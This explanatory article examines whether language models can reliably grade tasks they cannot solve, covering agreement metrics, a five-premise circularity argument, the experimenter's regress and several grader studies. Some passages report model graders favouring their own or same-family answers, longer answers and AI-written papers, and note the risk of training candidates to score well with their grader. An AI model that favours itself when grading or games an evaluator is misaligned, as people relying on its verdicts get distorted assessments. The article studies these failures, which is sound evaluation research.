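# Can a language model grade tasks it cannot yet solve?

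## How a language model's work is graded, and how a grader is checked

A language model is a program that produces text. To find out how good that text is, the people who build or use a model give it tasks and grade the results. Developers collect tasks into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring, so that they can compare models or check whether a new version has improved. They also use grades in training, adjusting a model toward whatever earns a high grade. The model being graded is called the candidate, and the person, program or other language model that grades it is called the grader.

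### Three kinds of grader

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software developers, divides graders into code, humans and language models.

Code is the cheapest grader. A program can compare the candidate's answer with a known correct answer, as in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has the candidate finish by submitting a small Python function that takes no input and returns the answer, often a whole number. The grading program runs the function for at most 30 seconds and awards 1 point for a correct result and 0 for anything else, regardless of the reasoning. To grade software, a program runs a set of tests on the candidate's code and checks whether they pass.

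A mechanical grade can be wrong if the stored answer or the grading program has an error. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its automatic grader for one problem in Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five model configurations that had in fact answered that problem correctly. Five months later Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

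When there is no short answer to check against, a person can read the work and grade it. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, brought thirty experts together for two days in October to grade five systems' attempts at ten problems. Anthropic's guide describes human grading as the gold standard for quality, but slow and expensive.

The remaining option is to prompt a second language model to read the candidate's work and give a verdict. Researchers call a model in this role an "LLM (large language model) judge".

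### What a model grader receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes grading by a language model as a function. The function takes the work to be graded, the criteria for judging it, an instruction about the form of the judgement and, optionally, reference material. It returns a result, often with an explanation and sometimes with suggestions for improvement.

Suppose the candidate has summarized a news article. A prompt for grading that summary alone contains the article, the summary and a request to rate its coherence or accuracy from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), for example, or to answer a yes/no question such as whether the article supports a given sentence. For pairwise grading, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a prompt that shows the article with two summaries, numbered 0 and 1, and asks only which is better. Some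 pairwise prompts let the grader declare a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones.

Model graders tend to match human opinion more closely when they compare two answers than when they score a single answer, according to Gu and colleagues. But a comparison gives less information, because a forced choice produces a winner even when both answers are wrong. The two formats can also give contradictory results. Li and colleagues note that a grader may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the one it scored 4 when it sees them side by side. The order of the answers in the prompt can also affect the result, so careful users run every comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

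Either format can give the grader a reference answer, a rubric or both. A reference answer is a solution to compare with the candidate's work, and a rubric, or marking scheme, lists what earns and loses points. For a mathematical proof, the prompt might contain the problem, the candidate's proof, a correct proof and a list of the steps that deserve credit. Without a reference answer or rubric, the grader has only the problem, the candidate's proof and whatever it learned in training.

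A program cannot reliably grade a proof by comparing it word by word with a correct one, because two correct proofs of a theorem may share hardly a line, and a worthless proof may differ from a correct one by a single symbol. Researchers built programs of this type, the best known being BLEU and ROUGE, to grade translations and summaries. These two score a text by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference text, and Gu and colleagues report that they perform poorly on stories and instructions. Reports are also hard to grade because, as Anthropic's guide points out, a market scan and a scientific report have different standards of completeness, experts may disagree about whether a given report meets them, and the underlying facts keep changing. Advice is no easier to grade, because a good reply to a person in distress can take many forms.

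Only people or models can grade this kind of work, and models are far cheaper. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 model graders in five weeks. List prices ran from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. At the top price, reading a 5,000-token proof costs 2.5 cents. First Proof's thirty experts spent two days grading at most fifty solutions, though the material was much harder. Anthropic recommends, in its developer documentation, using many automatically graded questions rather than a few graded by hand, even at some loss of quality per question. But Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that model graders came into wide use before anyone had properly established that their verdicts measure what they are supposed to.

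### Checking the grader

To check a grader, researchers usually have experts label a sample of the candidate's work, then compare the grader's verdicts with those labels. The labels serve as ground truth, meaning the correct verdict or the best available substitute for it. The simplest summary is the agreement rate, the share of items on which the grader's verdict matches the label.

A grader's rate of agreement with experts can be badly misleading. If experts find 70 of 100 answers to a set of hard questions wrong, a grader that fails every answer without reading it agrees with them 70% of the time. On harder questions, where 95 of the 100 answers are wrong, the same grader agrees with them 95% of the time.

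Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would give, as a fraction of the most by which it could:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader and the experts would agree if each kept its own overall pass rate but assigned passes and fails at random. The experts fail 70% of the answers and the grader fails 100%, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Observed agreement is also 0.7, so kappa is 0. A perfect grader would have a kappa of 1.

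A single figure can also fail to distinguish between two kinds of error, as two more graders of the same 100 answers show. A false positive is wrong work that the grader passes, and a false negative is right work that it fails.

| Grader | False positives (of 70 wrong) | False negatives (of 30 right) | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails everything | 0 | 30 | 70% | 0 |
| Lenient | 15 | 5 | 80% | 0.57 |
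| Strict | 5 | 15 | 80% | 0.47 |

The lenient and strict graders have the same agreement rate, and the lenient one has the higher kappa. But someone collecting correct solutions might well prefer the strict grader, because 5 of the 20 answers it passes are wrong, compared with 15 of the 40 the lenient one passes. Both graders are off by 10 percentage points on the candidate's overall score, which is 30%. The lenient one gives 40% and the strict one 20%. Which grader is better depends on the use, so agreement rate and kappa aren't enough to choose between them.

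The gap between agreement and kappa is large in practice. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 graders on JudgeBench, which has 350 items labeled for objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, agreed with 66% of the labels, but its kappa was only 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, reached 96% agreement and a kappa of 0.88. The ranking of graders also depends on the labels, because a grader that predicts people's preferences well may still be poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels record which of two answers people preferred, but only the thirteenth-highest on JudgeBench.

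A consistent grader still needs to be compared with experts. Another of the 21, the small model Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran it several times on the same items. But it also strongly favored the answer in one of the two positions in the prompt, and its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.29.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) states the usual standard, which is that a model grader is reliable when it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. The kappa a model grader needs therefore varies considerably by task. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between human graders was 0.80 over 1,994 items. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), where experts graded machine-written surveys of research literature, their kappa with one another was only 0.70, so the model grader's 0.65 was close to the human level.

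A grader's average agreement with humans can also hide poor agreement on particular criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) covers replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Three model graders had kappas between 0.56 and 0.75 against the human consensus, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74. But the majority vote's kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 for whether a reply embellished to 0.97 for whether it failed to refer the user to help.

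These checks assume that the experts' labels are correct, but sometimes the labels are unreliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, found a median agreement rate of 0.83 across 13 studies. In one study, the same grader scored 0.83 when it had to match any one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute some of this problem to how researchers collect human judgements, often with vague instructions and criteria that annotators interpret differently.

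### Frontier tasks

Expert labels are hardest to get for the tasks that are hardest for the candidates. A frontier task is one that the best models at a given time solve only sometimes or not at all. The set of frontier tasks can change within months.

FrontierMath's Tier 4 lasted fourteen months before Epoch AI declared it saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the top that it could no longer tell strong models apart. Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, most of them written by mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, and warned that some might resist AI for decades. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a record of 13% by GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record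 on FrontierMath* reported a top score of 38%. The June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the problems and removed 7, so later scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones, but they clearly kept rising. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2%, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had solved before.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. Unsolved problems have no stored answer to grade against, and checking a written proof takes experts a lot of work. Candidates must therefore write their proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step.

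With a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to 5. Across all attempts, it solved one of the five in six tries out of six and another in only one out of three. On the other 63 problems, 172 attempts produced no verified proof.

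## The circular argument, premise by premise

Epoch AI could grade attempts at unsolved Erdős problems because a program can check a proof written in Lean. Most difficult work has no such check, so developers often turn to a second model for a grade. The case against trusting that grade has five premises:

1. Where no mechanical check exists, a grade is worth trusting only if the grader can tell right work from wrong.
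2. Telling right work from wrong takes about as much ability as doing the work.
3. On frontier tasks, no available grader has more of that ability than the candidate.
4. The only way to show that a grader is reliable is to compare its verdicts with correct verdicts on tasks of the same kind.
5. On frontier tasks, correct verdicts are missing or come from graders of the same kind as the one being tested.

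If all five hold, a model's grade on a frontier task is unreliable, and nobody can tell by how much.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this argument. It describes a situation in which people can no longer write reliable frontier questions, verify a proposed reference answer, judge a whole solution or tell a hard question from a badly posed one. Any one of these failures is enough to cause trouble. The paper also points out that having a model write the answer key doesn't help by itself, because the people relying on the key still can't tell whether it is correct.

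Premise 2 is the most open to doubt. According to an article in the magazine ACM Queue, most people can spot a mistake in a first grader's mathematics, but few can spot one in PhD-level mathematics. This shows that grading gets harder as the work gets harder, which is a weaker claim than premise 2. Many mathematicians can follow a proof they would never have found. Experiments are needed to determine how far the same is true of language models.

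Premise 3 nearly follows from the definition of a frontier task when the grader is a model. If the best models rarely or never solve a task, no other model is well ahead of them. But the premise also covers people, and for them the word "available" is important, because someone able to judge the work may exist but have no time to read it.

### Two circles

The first three premises form a circle of competence. A model can grade the work only if it could nearly have done it, and the only models close to that level are the ones whose ability is in question. The last two premises form a circle of validation. Developers need a set of correct verdicts to check the grader's verdicts, but they turned to the grader because they had no such set.

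Even if a model can grade tasks it cannot solve, its developers still need a way to check its grades. Suppose a company builds a grader that judges research proofs correctly 99% of the time. It runs this grader and an ordinary one on the same 50 proofs, none of which any expert has read, and the two disagree on 20. On each of those 20 proofs exactly one grader is wrong, but the company can't tell which, so it has no good reason to believe its new grader is excellent. The better grader may even look worse if the ordinary one writes more confident explanations.

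The reverse can also happen. Suppose specialists spend months establishing correct verdicts on the 50 proofs, and the company finds that its grader has a kappa of only 0.1 against them. The company now knows how bad the grader is and might use that to correct a candidate's average score on similar proofs, but it still can't use the grader to decide which of the next 50 proofs to believe.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the circularity is built in and that neither a better model nor calibration can remove it. It argues that a candidate's answer and a grader's verdict are the same kind of thing, so one can't justify the other. This argument seems too sweeping. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 96% of the correctness labels on JudgeBench, which did not depend on its verdicts. A record like that is a reason to trust a grader's verdicts on similar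 items, whatever kind of system the grader is, but circularity becomes a problem where no such record exists.

### Three examples

The premises fare very differently from one task to another, as a number to factor, a long proof and a business plan show.

**Factoring a large number.** In 1991 the company RSA published a list of large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged the public to find the primes. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit number from the list, which Weis found with Anthropic's Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years. Checking the result means multiplying two 135-digit numbers, which a laptop does in far less than a second.

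So premise 2 is false for factoring. The person checking doesn't need to know how the candidate found the answer. Earlier the same month an engineer, Eric Lu, posted a 130-digit divisor of another number on the list and said almost nothing about his method. Hall explained in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that a single division was enough to confirm it. The circle of validation isn't a problem either, because people have tested multiplication programs on many smaller numbers and the procedure is the same for large ones.

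Suppose a candidate submits a forty-page proof with one false lemma, an intermediate result that later steps rely on. The lemma, on page 23, states that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. A grader that tries the first forty values of n, 0 to 39, will find a prime every time, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Once somebody has pointed out this error, a schoolchild can confirm it. Finding it is much harder, because the grader has no reason to look at page 23 and the proof contains hundreds of other claims that look just as plausible. A false lemma in real research would usually be far better hidden. Marro and colleagues make the same point about a 50-page proof, where certifying the whole may be infeasible but checking one alleged error is often manageable.

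Premise 2 is therefore false for confirming an error, but it may still be true for certifying a proof. A confirmed error shows that the proof fails as written, whereas finding no error doesn't show that the proof is correct, because the graders may have missed something. Even when an error is confirmed, the theorem may still follow from a weaker lemma, and deciding whether it does can take serious mathematics.

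Premise 5 is only partly true here. Few correct verdicts on long proofs are available, but most long proofs do have a correct verdict.

A question about business strategy may have no agreed answer. Suppose a supermarket chain is losing customers, and the candidate recommends closing a third of its shops and spending the savings on lower prices. A grader can check the arithmetic and notice if the plan counts the same savings twice. It is harder to judge whether the plan is the right one, because experienced managers might well disagree, and if the chain adopts it, nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

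Here premise 5 holds, and waiting won't change that. It would also hold for a simple plan by a weak model, so the circle of validation can arise without a frontier task. Premise 2 becomes hard even to apply, because it assumes there is a fact about which work is right. Marro and colleagues accept that their approach, which relies on errors that people can check one at a time, is poorly suited to subjective evaluation.

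A panel of consultants could supply labels, but AI4RA's *Evaluating LLMs with…LLMs* warns that human evaluators can bring substantial bias when no answer is truly correct. A grader that matches the consultants may therefore have learned what consultants tend to like. Chehbouni and colleagues add that when humans are very unsure of their labels, a model grader's correlation with those labels can be artificially high.

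### Faults that are not circular

Model graders have several other well-known faults that are easy to confuse with the circular argument. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists some of them: graders tend to score models of their own family higher, and they can favor longer answers, a particular style or certain keywords. All of these can occur on tasks a child could do. For example, a grader might score a rambling solution to 17 × 24 above a one-line solution, though both give 408.

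On easy tasks, researchers can measure such faults against known answers and often reduce them. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a team led from Cambridge, found that model reviewers accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as readily as human-written ones. The team rewarded the next reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. To stop it from rejecting everything, they also tested it on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. The new reviewer was harsher and held both kinds of paper to a similar standard.

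A researcher can measure some of a grader's biases without knowing the correct answers, for example by padding a solution with empty sentences and checking whether its grade goes up. But this test measures only the effect of padding, and a grader without this bias can still miss a false lemma in a long proof.

Leaked test questions are a different problem. If the questions and answers were in the candidate's training data, a perfect grader will give it full marks, and every mark will be correct. The mistake is taking the score as evidence of how the candidate will do on new questions.

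Training a model to score well with its grader comes closer to the circular argument, and some researchers call it circular. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) defines circularity as a feedback loop in which the grader's assumptions and the developers' design decisions reinforce each other. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives a deliberately silly example from search engines. Suppose researchers define the relevant documents for a query as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method. BM25 then gets a perfect score, however poor its results are. This happens even when the queries are easy, but a person who reads the 20 documents will notice the problem. On a frontier task, there may be nobody who can check the results, so the same fault can go unnoticed for much longer.

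### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described the same circle of validation in physics in 1975 and later named it the experimenter's regress.

His main case was the search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that he had detected them with a large aluminum bar meant to vibrate as they passed. He reported about seven a day. According to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, his detection rate was 1,000 times what physicists expected from calculations based on Einstein's theory. Six other experiments detected no waves.

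Those six results counted against Weber only if the six detectors worked, and nobody had a confirmed gravitational wave to test a detector on. Weber criticized all six experiments, and according to Feiten in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, some of Weber's critics found fault with five of them. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, Franklin (1999) summarizes the regress by saying that a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Replacing "apparatus" with "grader" and "outcome" with "verdict" gives very nearly premises 4 and 5.

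Collins thought that some experiments avoid this problem. He studied a type of laser that physicists found very hard to build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes him saying that in this case "the circle was readily broken", because a working laser could vaporize concrete. Everyone agreed on what counted as success, as everyone does with factoring.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that scientists can calibrate an instrument on signals they already understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of a new spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths of light a substance gives off. If it reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen, physicists have a reason to trust its readings of other substances. Weber's critics similarly fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and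 picked them up, while Weber's method of analysis failed to find such pulses.

Collins answers that calibration assumes the known signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the unknown one. A pulse applied to one end of a bar may not act like a gravitational wave passing through the whole bar. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim longer if he had refused the test. Franklin replies that the two signals are clearly similar in most experiments, that physicists work hard to establish the similarity when it isn't clear, and that gravitational waves were an unusual case.

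Franklin has the stronger argument about Weber, partly because the critics had evidence that didn't depend on calibration. Weber had once reported simultaneous signals from two detectors whose data had been recorded four hours apart. Finding coincidences in such data showed that his method was unsound, whether or not gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. This counts against premise 4, because the critics could identify an unreliable method without a correct verdict on any real signal. The same evidence could not have shown that a method was reliable, though.

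For model graders, the known signals are tasks with established answers, such as competition problems, and the unknown ones are frontier tasks. Unfortunately, this looks more like Weber's case than like the spectrometer, because frontier tasks differ from the calibration tasks in difficulty, which we would expect to affect a grader's accuracy. The candidate answers differ too. A weak model's wrong proof often has an obvious gap, while a strong model's may read like a correct proof throughout. A grader that catches weak models' errors by noticing obvious gaps could therefore pass nearly all of a strong model's wrong proofs.

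Several researchers describe similar limits. AISI says that users need to evaluate a grader's reliability for their specific task. Laura Dietz, who works on search engines, argues that a validation study certifies a grader only for systems similar to those in the study. Iacob and colleagues note that training a new grader on known answers "just moves the problem one level higher", since the candidates eventually become too capable for that grader as well. Their fixed set of examples keeps successive graders from drifting, but also limits them to what those examples can measure.

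Time helps in some fields. Physicists detected gravitational waves in September 2015 with far more sensitive instruments, and Collins (2018) accepts in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that from then on physicists could judge an experiment by its results. Frontier tasks in mathematics also become ordinary, often within a year or two, and researchers can then check the old grades. By then they will probably be using a different grader on harder tasks.

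### Which premise each way out denies

| Way out | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Test whether models can grade work they can't do | Premise 2, that grading takes about as much ability as doing the task |
| Use a mechanical check, such as a proof checker | Premise 2, and that the task has to go to a model grader at all |
| Give the grader a correct answer or a marking scheme | Premise 2, since comparing takes less ability than judging unaided |
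| Ask human experts | Premise 3, that no available grader is more able than the candidate, and premise 5, that correct verdicts are missing |
| Use a stronger model or a panel of models | Premise 3 |
| Test the grader indirectly, for example for consistency | Premise 4, that only correct verdicts can show whether a grader is reliable |

Even if all five premises are true, the grades could be of some use. A grader that is often wrong about individual proofs may still be right more often than chance, and over several hundred proofs that could be enough to tell a strong candidate from a weak one.

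## Must a grader be able to solve the task?

Premise 2 of the circular argument is that telling right work from wrong takes about as much ability as doing the work. Researchers can test it by having a model answer some questions and then grade other models' answers to the same questions. If the premise is true, the model should grade badly on the questions it got wrong.

### Grading answers to finance questions

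Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran a detailed test of this kind in *No Free Labels*. Financial analysts wrote 160 questions from scratch, each with a worked answer, spending about an hour on each. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the candidate has to show the effect on the company's accounts after nine months. The correct expense is $7,875, which is nine months of the average annual rent of $10,500, although the company has paid only $3,000 by then.

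The team added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, with reference answers written by GPT-4. Of these answers, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. In one, GPT-4 lost a minus sign and concluded that a triangle with an area of 3 had an area of 0. The team corrected the answers before using them.

Six models from 2024 answered all 200 questions. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 68% of the finance questions right. Three annotators then labeled each of the 1,200 answers correct, incorrect or unsure, counting an answer as incorrect if it contained any mistake. The team dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure.

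Five of the six models also served as graders. In the pairwise task, a grader saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. It saw each pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, the team counted the result as a tie. Each grader worked under three conditions, with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference. The table gives each grader's agreement with the experts (kappa), split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

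| Grader | Own answer right: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Own answer wrong: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

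Without a reference answer, every grader did much worse on the questions it had got wrong, and Phi 4 did no better than chance on them. Seeing its own answer made GPT-4o a better grader when that answer was right and a worse one when the answer was wrong. Seeing the human-written answer brought its kappa above 0.8 in both cases.

The same pattern appeared when the graders judged one answer at a time. Without a reference, their kappas ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 on questions they had answered correctly and from 0.03 to 0.18 on the others. Giving them the human-written answer raised the second range to between 0.56 and 0.81. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

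To find out what made the human references useful, the team varied the reference on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. Over all five graders, kappa was 0.69 with the human-written answer and 0.61 with GPT-4o's correct answer, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with the answer to an unrelated question. When people edited the human answer to contain a mistake, kappa fell to 0.21. So the reference has to be correct, but it doesn't much matter whether a person or a model wrote it.

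The score fell to 0.21 partly because the graders followed the prompt, which stated that the reference was always correct. GPT-4o sometimes identified the reference as wrong and passed a correct answer anyway. The team did not see any other grader do this.

The graders also showed self-preference. On average, they passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, whatever the reference. The gap was particularly large when they had no reference or only their own answer as the reference, and a human-written reference narrowed it.

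### Are the failed questions simply harder to grade?

These results have another possible explanation. The questions a model gets wrong tend to be hard, and wrong answers to hard questions may contain subtler mistakes. A grader might then misjudge those answers even if it could solve the questions.

GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it graded the same pairs of answers with the correct solution in view. It could evidently read the answers and compare them with a correct one, so its kappa was low without the solution because it didn't have the correct answer.

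Some of the recovery may come from how the experts labeled the answers, though. They were given the same human-written reference and told to grade as if it were correct, so a grader with that reference agrees with them even where the reference is wrong. One published reference uses an appraised value about $6,000 below the one in its question, although the rounded result is the same. But analysts had checked every finance reference, and a few remaining errors could hardly account for a rise of 0.5.

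A cleaner test would compare graders that can solve a given question with graders that can't. Krumdick and colleagues come closest with the questions that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had answered correctly. Without a reference answer, kappa on these questions was 0.56 for graders that had also answered correctly and 0.22 for graders that hadn't. Difficulty could still explain part of the gap, because the weaker graders presumably failed the harder questions.

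Difficulty seems to matter apart from the grader's ability to solve the task. *AgentJudgeBench* tests graders on tasks in which the candidate has to call software tools. Agreement with the correct verdicts fell as the tasks got harder, even when the graders were shown a correct answer, and it fell 1.5 times as fast when they weren't. On the hard tasks without an answer, all six graders scored between 77% and 82%, whatever their size. We would expect the larger models to do better if only solving ability mattered.

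The finance study has other limits. Its graders are small or old by current standards, most of its questions come from one field, and its experts were nine analysts at one company. The answers it dropped as ambiguous were probably among the hardest to grade. It also sorted questions into those a grader could and couldn't answer based on a single attempt at each. A question that a model solves half the time lands in either group by luck, which blurs the contrast between the groups, so the true gap may be larger than the table shows.

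Two other studies suggest the same, though neither repeats the experiment. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their average accuracy on substance was below 40%, and the grades another model gave them differed substantially from human examiners' grades. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model compared answers that a smaller model had written with and without a user's feedback. It chose the version with feedback 87.7% of the time on queries where it could improve its own answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it couldn't, which is still far above the 50% that guessing would give.

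### The case for a weak link

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They had eleven models from Meta, Google and Mistral judge whether each answer from three weaker models was correct. The answers covered 21 tasks, ranging from school arithmetic to creative writing.

Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better graders. Each model was also much better at grading answers to the questions it had answered correctly itself. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the rest. F1 combines the share of passed answers that are right with the share of right answers that pass.

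But F1 also depends on how many of the answers are right. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, on easy and hard questions alike. If 80 of 100 answers are right, it passes 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.90. If only 20 are right, the same grader passes 18 right answers and 32 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.51. Weak candidates usually fail the questions that a stronger grader fails, so some of the gap between 89% and 33% will be due to there being fewer right answers on those questions.

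To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated the partial correlation between answering a question correctly and grading it correctly, holding fixed whether the candidate was right. A value of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eleven graders and three sets of tasks, 25 of the 33 correlations were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. They concluded that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to answer.

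That conclusion seems too strong, given their own more detailed results. This is how often Llama 3.1 405B gave the correct verdict on MMLU-Pro:

| | Grader had answered correctly | Grader had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's answer right | 96% | 74% |
| Candidate's answer wrong | 60% | 31% |

When the candidate was right, this grader was 22 percentage points more accurate on questions it could answer itself than on those it couldn't. When the candidate was wrong, the gap was 29 points. All eleven graders did better in both cases on questions they had answered correctly. Yet the partial correlation for this grader was only 0.28, which is conventionally considered weak. Correlations between two yes/no outcomes often look small. For example, the correlation would also be 0.28 if a model could answer exactly half the questions and graded 64% of answers correctly on that half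 and 36% on the other. Most people choosing a grader would care a great deal about that 28-point difference.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both look at individual questions, and in both a grader does worse on the questions it can't answer. Krumdick and colleagues report the gap directly, while the correlation makes it look smaller. Lin and colleagues also find that whether the answer being graded is right or wrong matters even more. On questions Llama could answer, it was 36 points less accurate at grading wrong answers than right ones, because it too often passed wrong answers.

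Premise 2 is therefore a tendency, not a strict rule. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B identified some correct answers to finance questions they had failed, with kappas of 0.30 and 0.39. That is better than chance but a poor basis for trusting any particular verdict.

The tendency may also be limited to tasks where there is something to solve. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that no standard benchmark score consistently predicted how well a model judged whether replies were safe. This isn't very surprising, because a grader has to apply the experts' definition of safety, and being good at mathematics may not help much with that.

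### JudgeBench, then and now

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* on the assumption that a model which can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because GPT-4o wrote both answers, a grader couldn't rely on differences in style between models. The benchmark has 350 pairs covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

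A grader got credit for a pair of answers if it chose correctly in both orders, or chose correctly in one and called a tie in the other. A grader that guessed at random and kept the same choice in both orders would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt and 57% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, scored highest, at 81%.

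The team also had four of the models solve the questions themselves. Llama 3.1 405B solved 58% and judged 57% of the pairs correctly. The other three gave these results:

| Model | All questions: solved / judged | Mathematics: solved / judged | Coding: solved / judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% / 57% | 59% / 75% | 74% / 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65% / 64% | 61% / 66% | 88% / 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% / 47% | 38% / 64% | 64% / 26% |

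Tan and colleagues take the similar overall figures for judging and solving as evidence that the two are closely related. But the comparison makes the graders look better than they are, because random guessing judges about half the pairs correctly and solves very few of the problems. GPT-4o could solve more than half of these questions but was only slightly better than chance at judging answers to them, partly because the team chose questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable.

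The relationship between solving and grading also depends on the subject. In coding, all three models in the table solved problems more often than they judged solutions correctly, so a model that could write a working program couldn't always recognize one. In mathematics they judged better than they solved, perhaps because a grader can find a faulty step without completing the solution.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Norman and colleagues recorded 96% for Claude Opus 4.6, which means it got only about 14 of the 350 pairs wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench*, a database entry covering 19 models, still lists the benchmark as not saturated, but the benchmark can't have much room left to distinguish between the best graders.

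In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied for the best score among the graders they tested. They focused on JEV, a cheap grader that returns a verdict and a probability without writing out its reasoning. JEV came within three percentage points of GPT-6 Astra on tasks where the verdict could be read directly from the text, such as checking an answer against supplied evidence. It was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a grader has to work out the verdict. Blinded human reviewers sided with GPT-6 Astra on 57 of 69 disputed JudgeBench pairs and with JEV on one.

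Premise 2 roughly predicts this, since a grader's ability matters more when the verdict depends more on solving something. But the high scores don't show that current models can grade what they can't solve. These questions were difficult for GPT-4o in 2024, and the models that now grade them well are also much better at answering such questions.

### How graders go wrong

A grader that can't solve a question might work out a wrong answer and fail any answer that differs from it. It might share the candidate's misconception and pass the resulting mistake. Or it might find no obvious error and pass the answer because it sounds fluent and confident.

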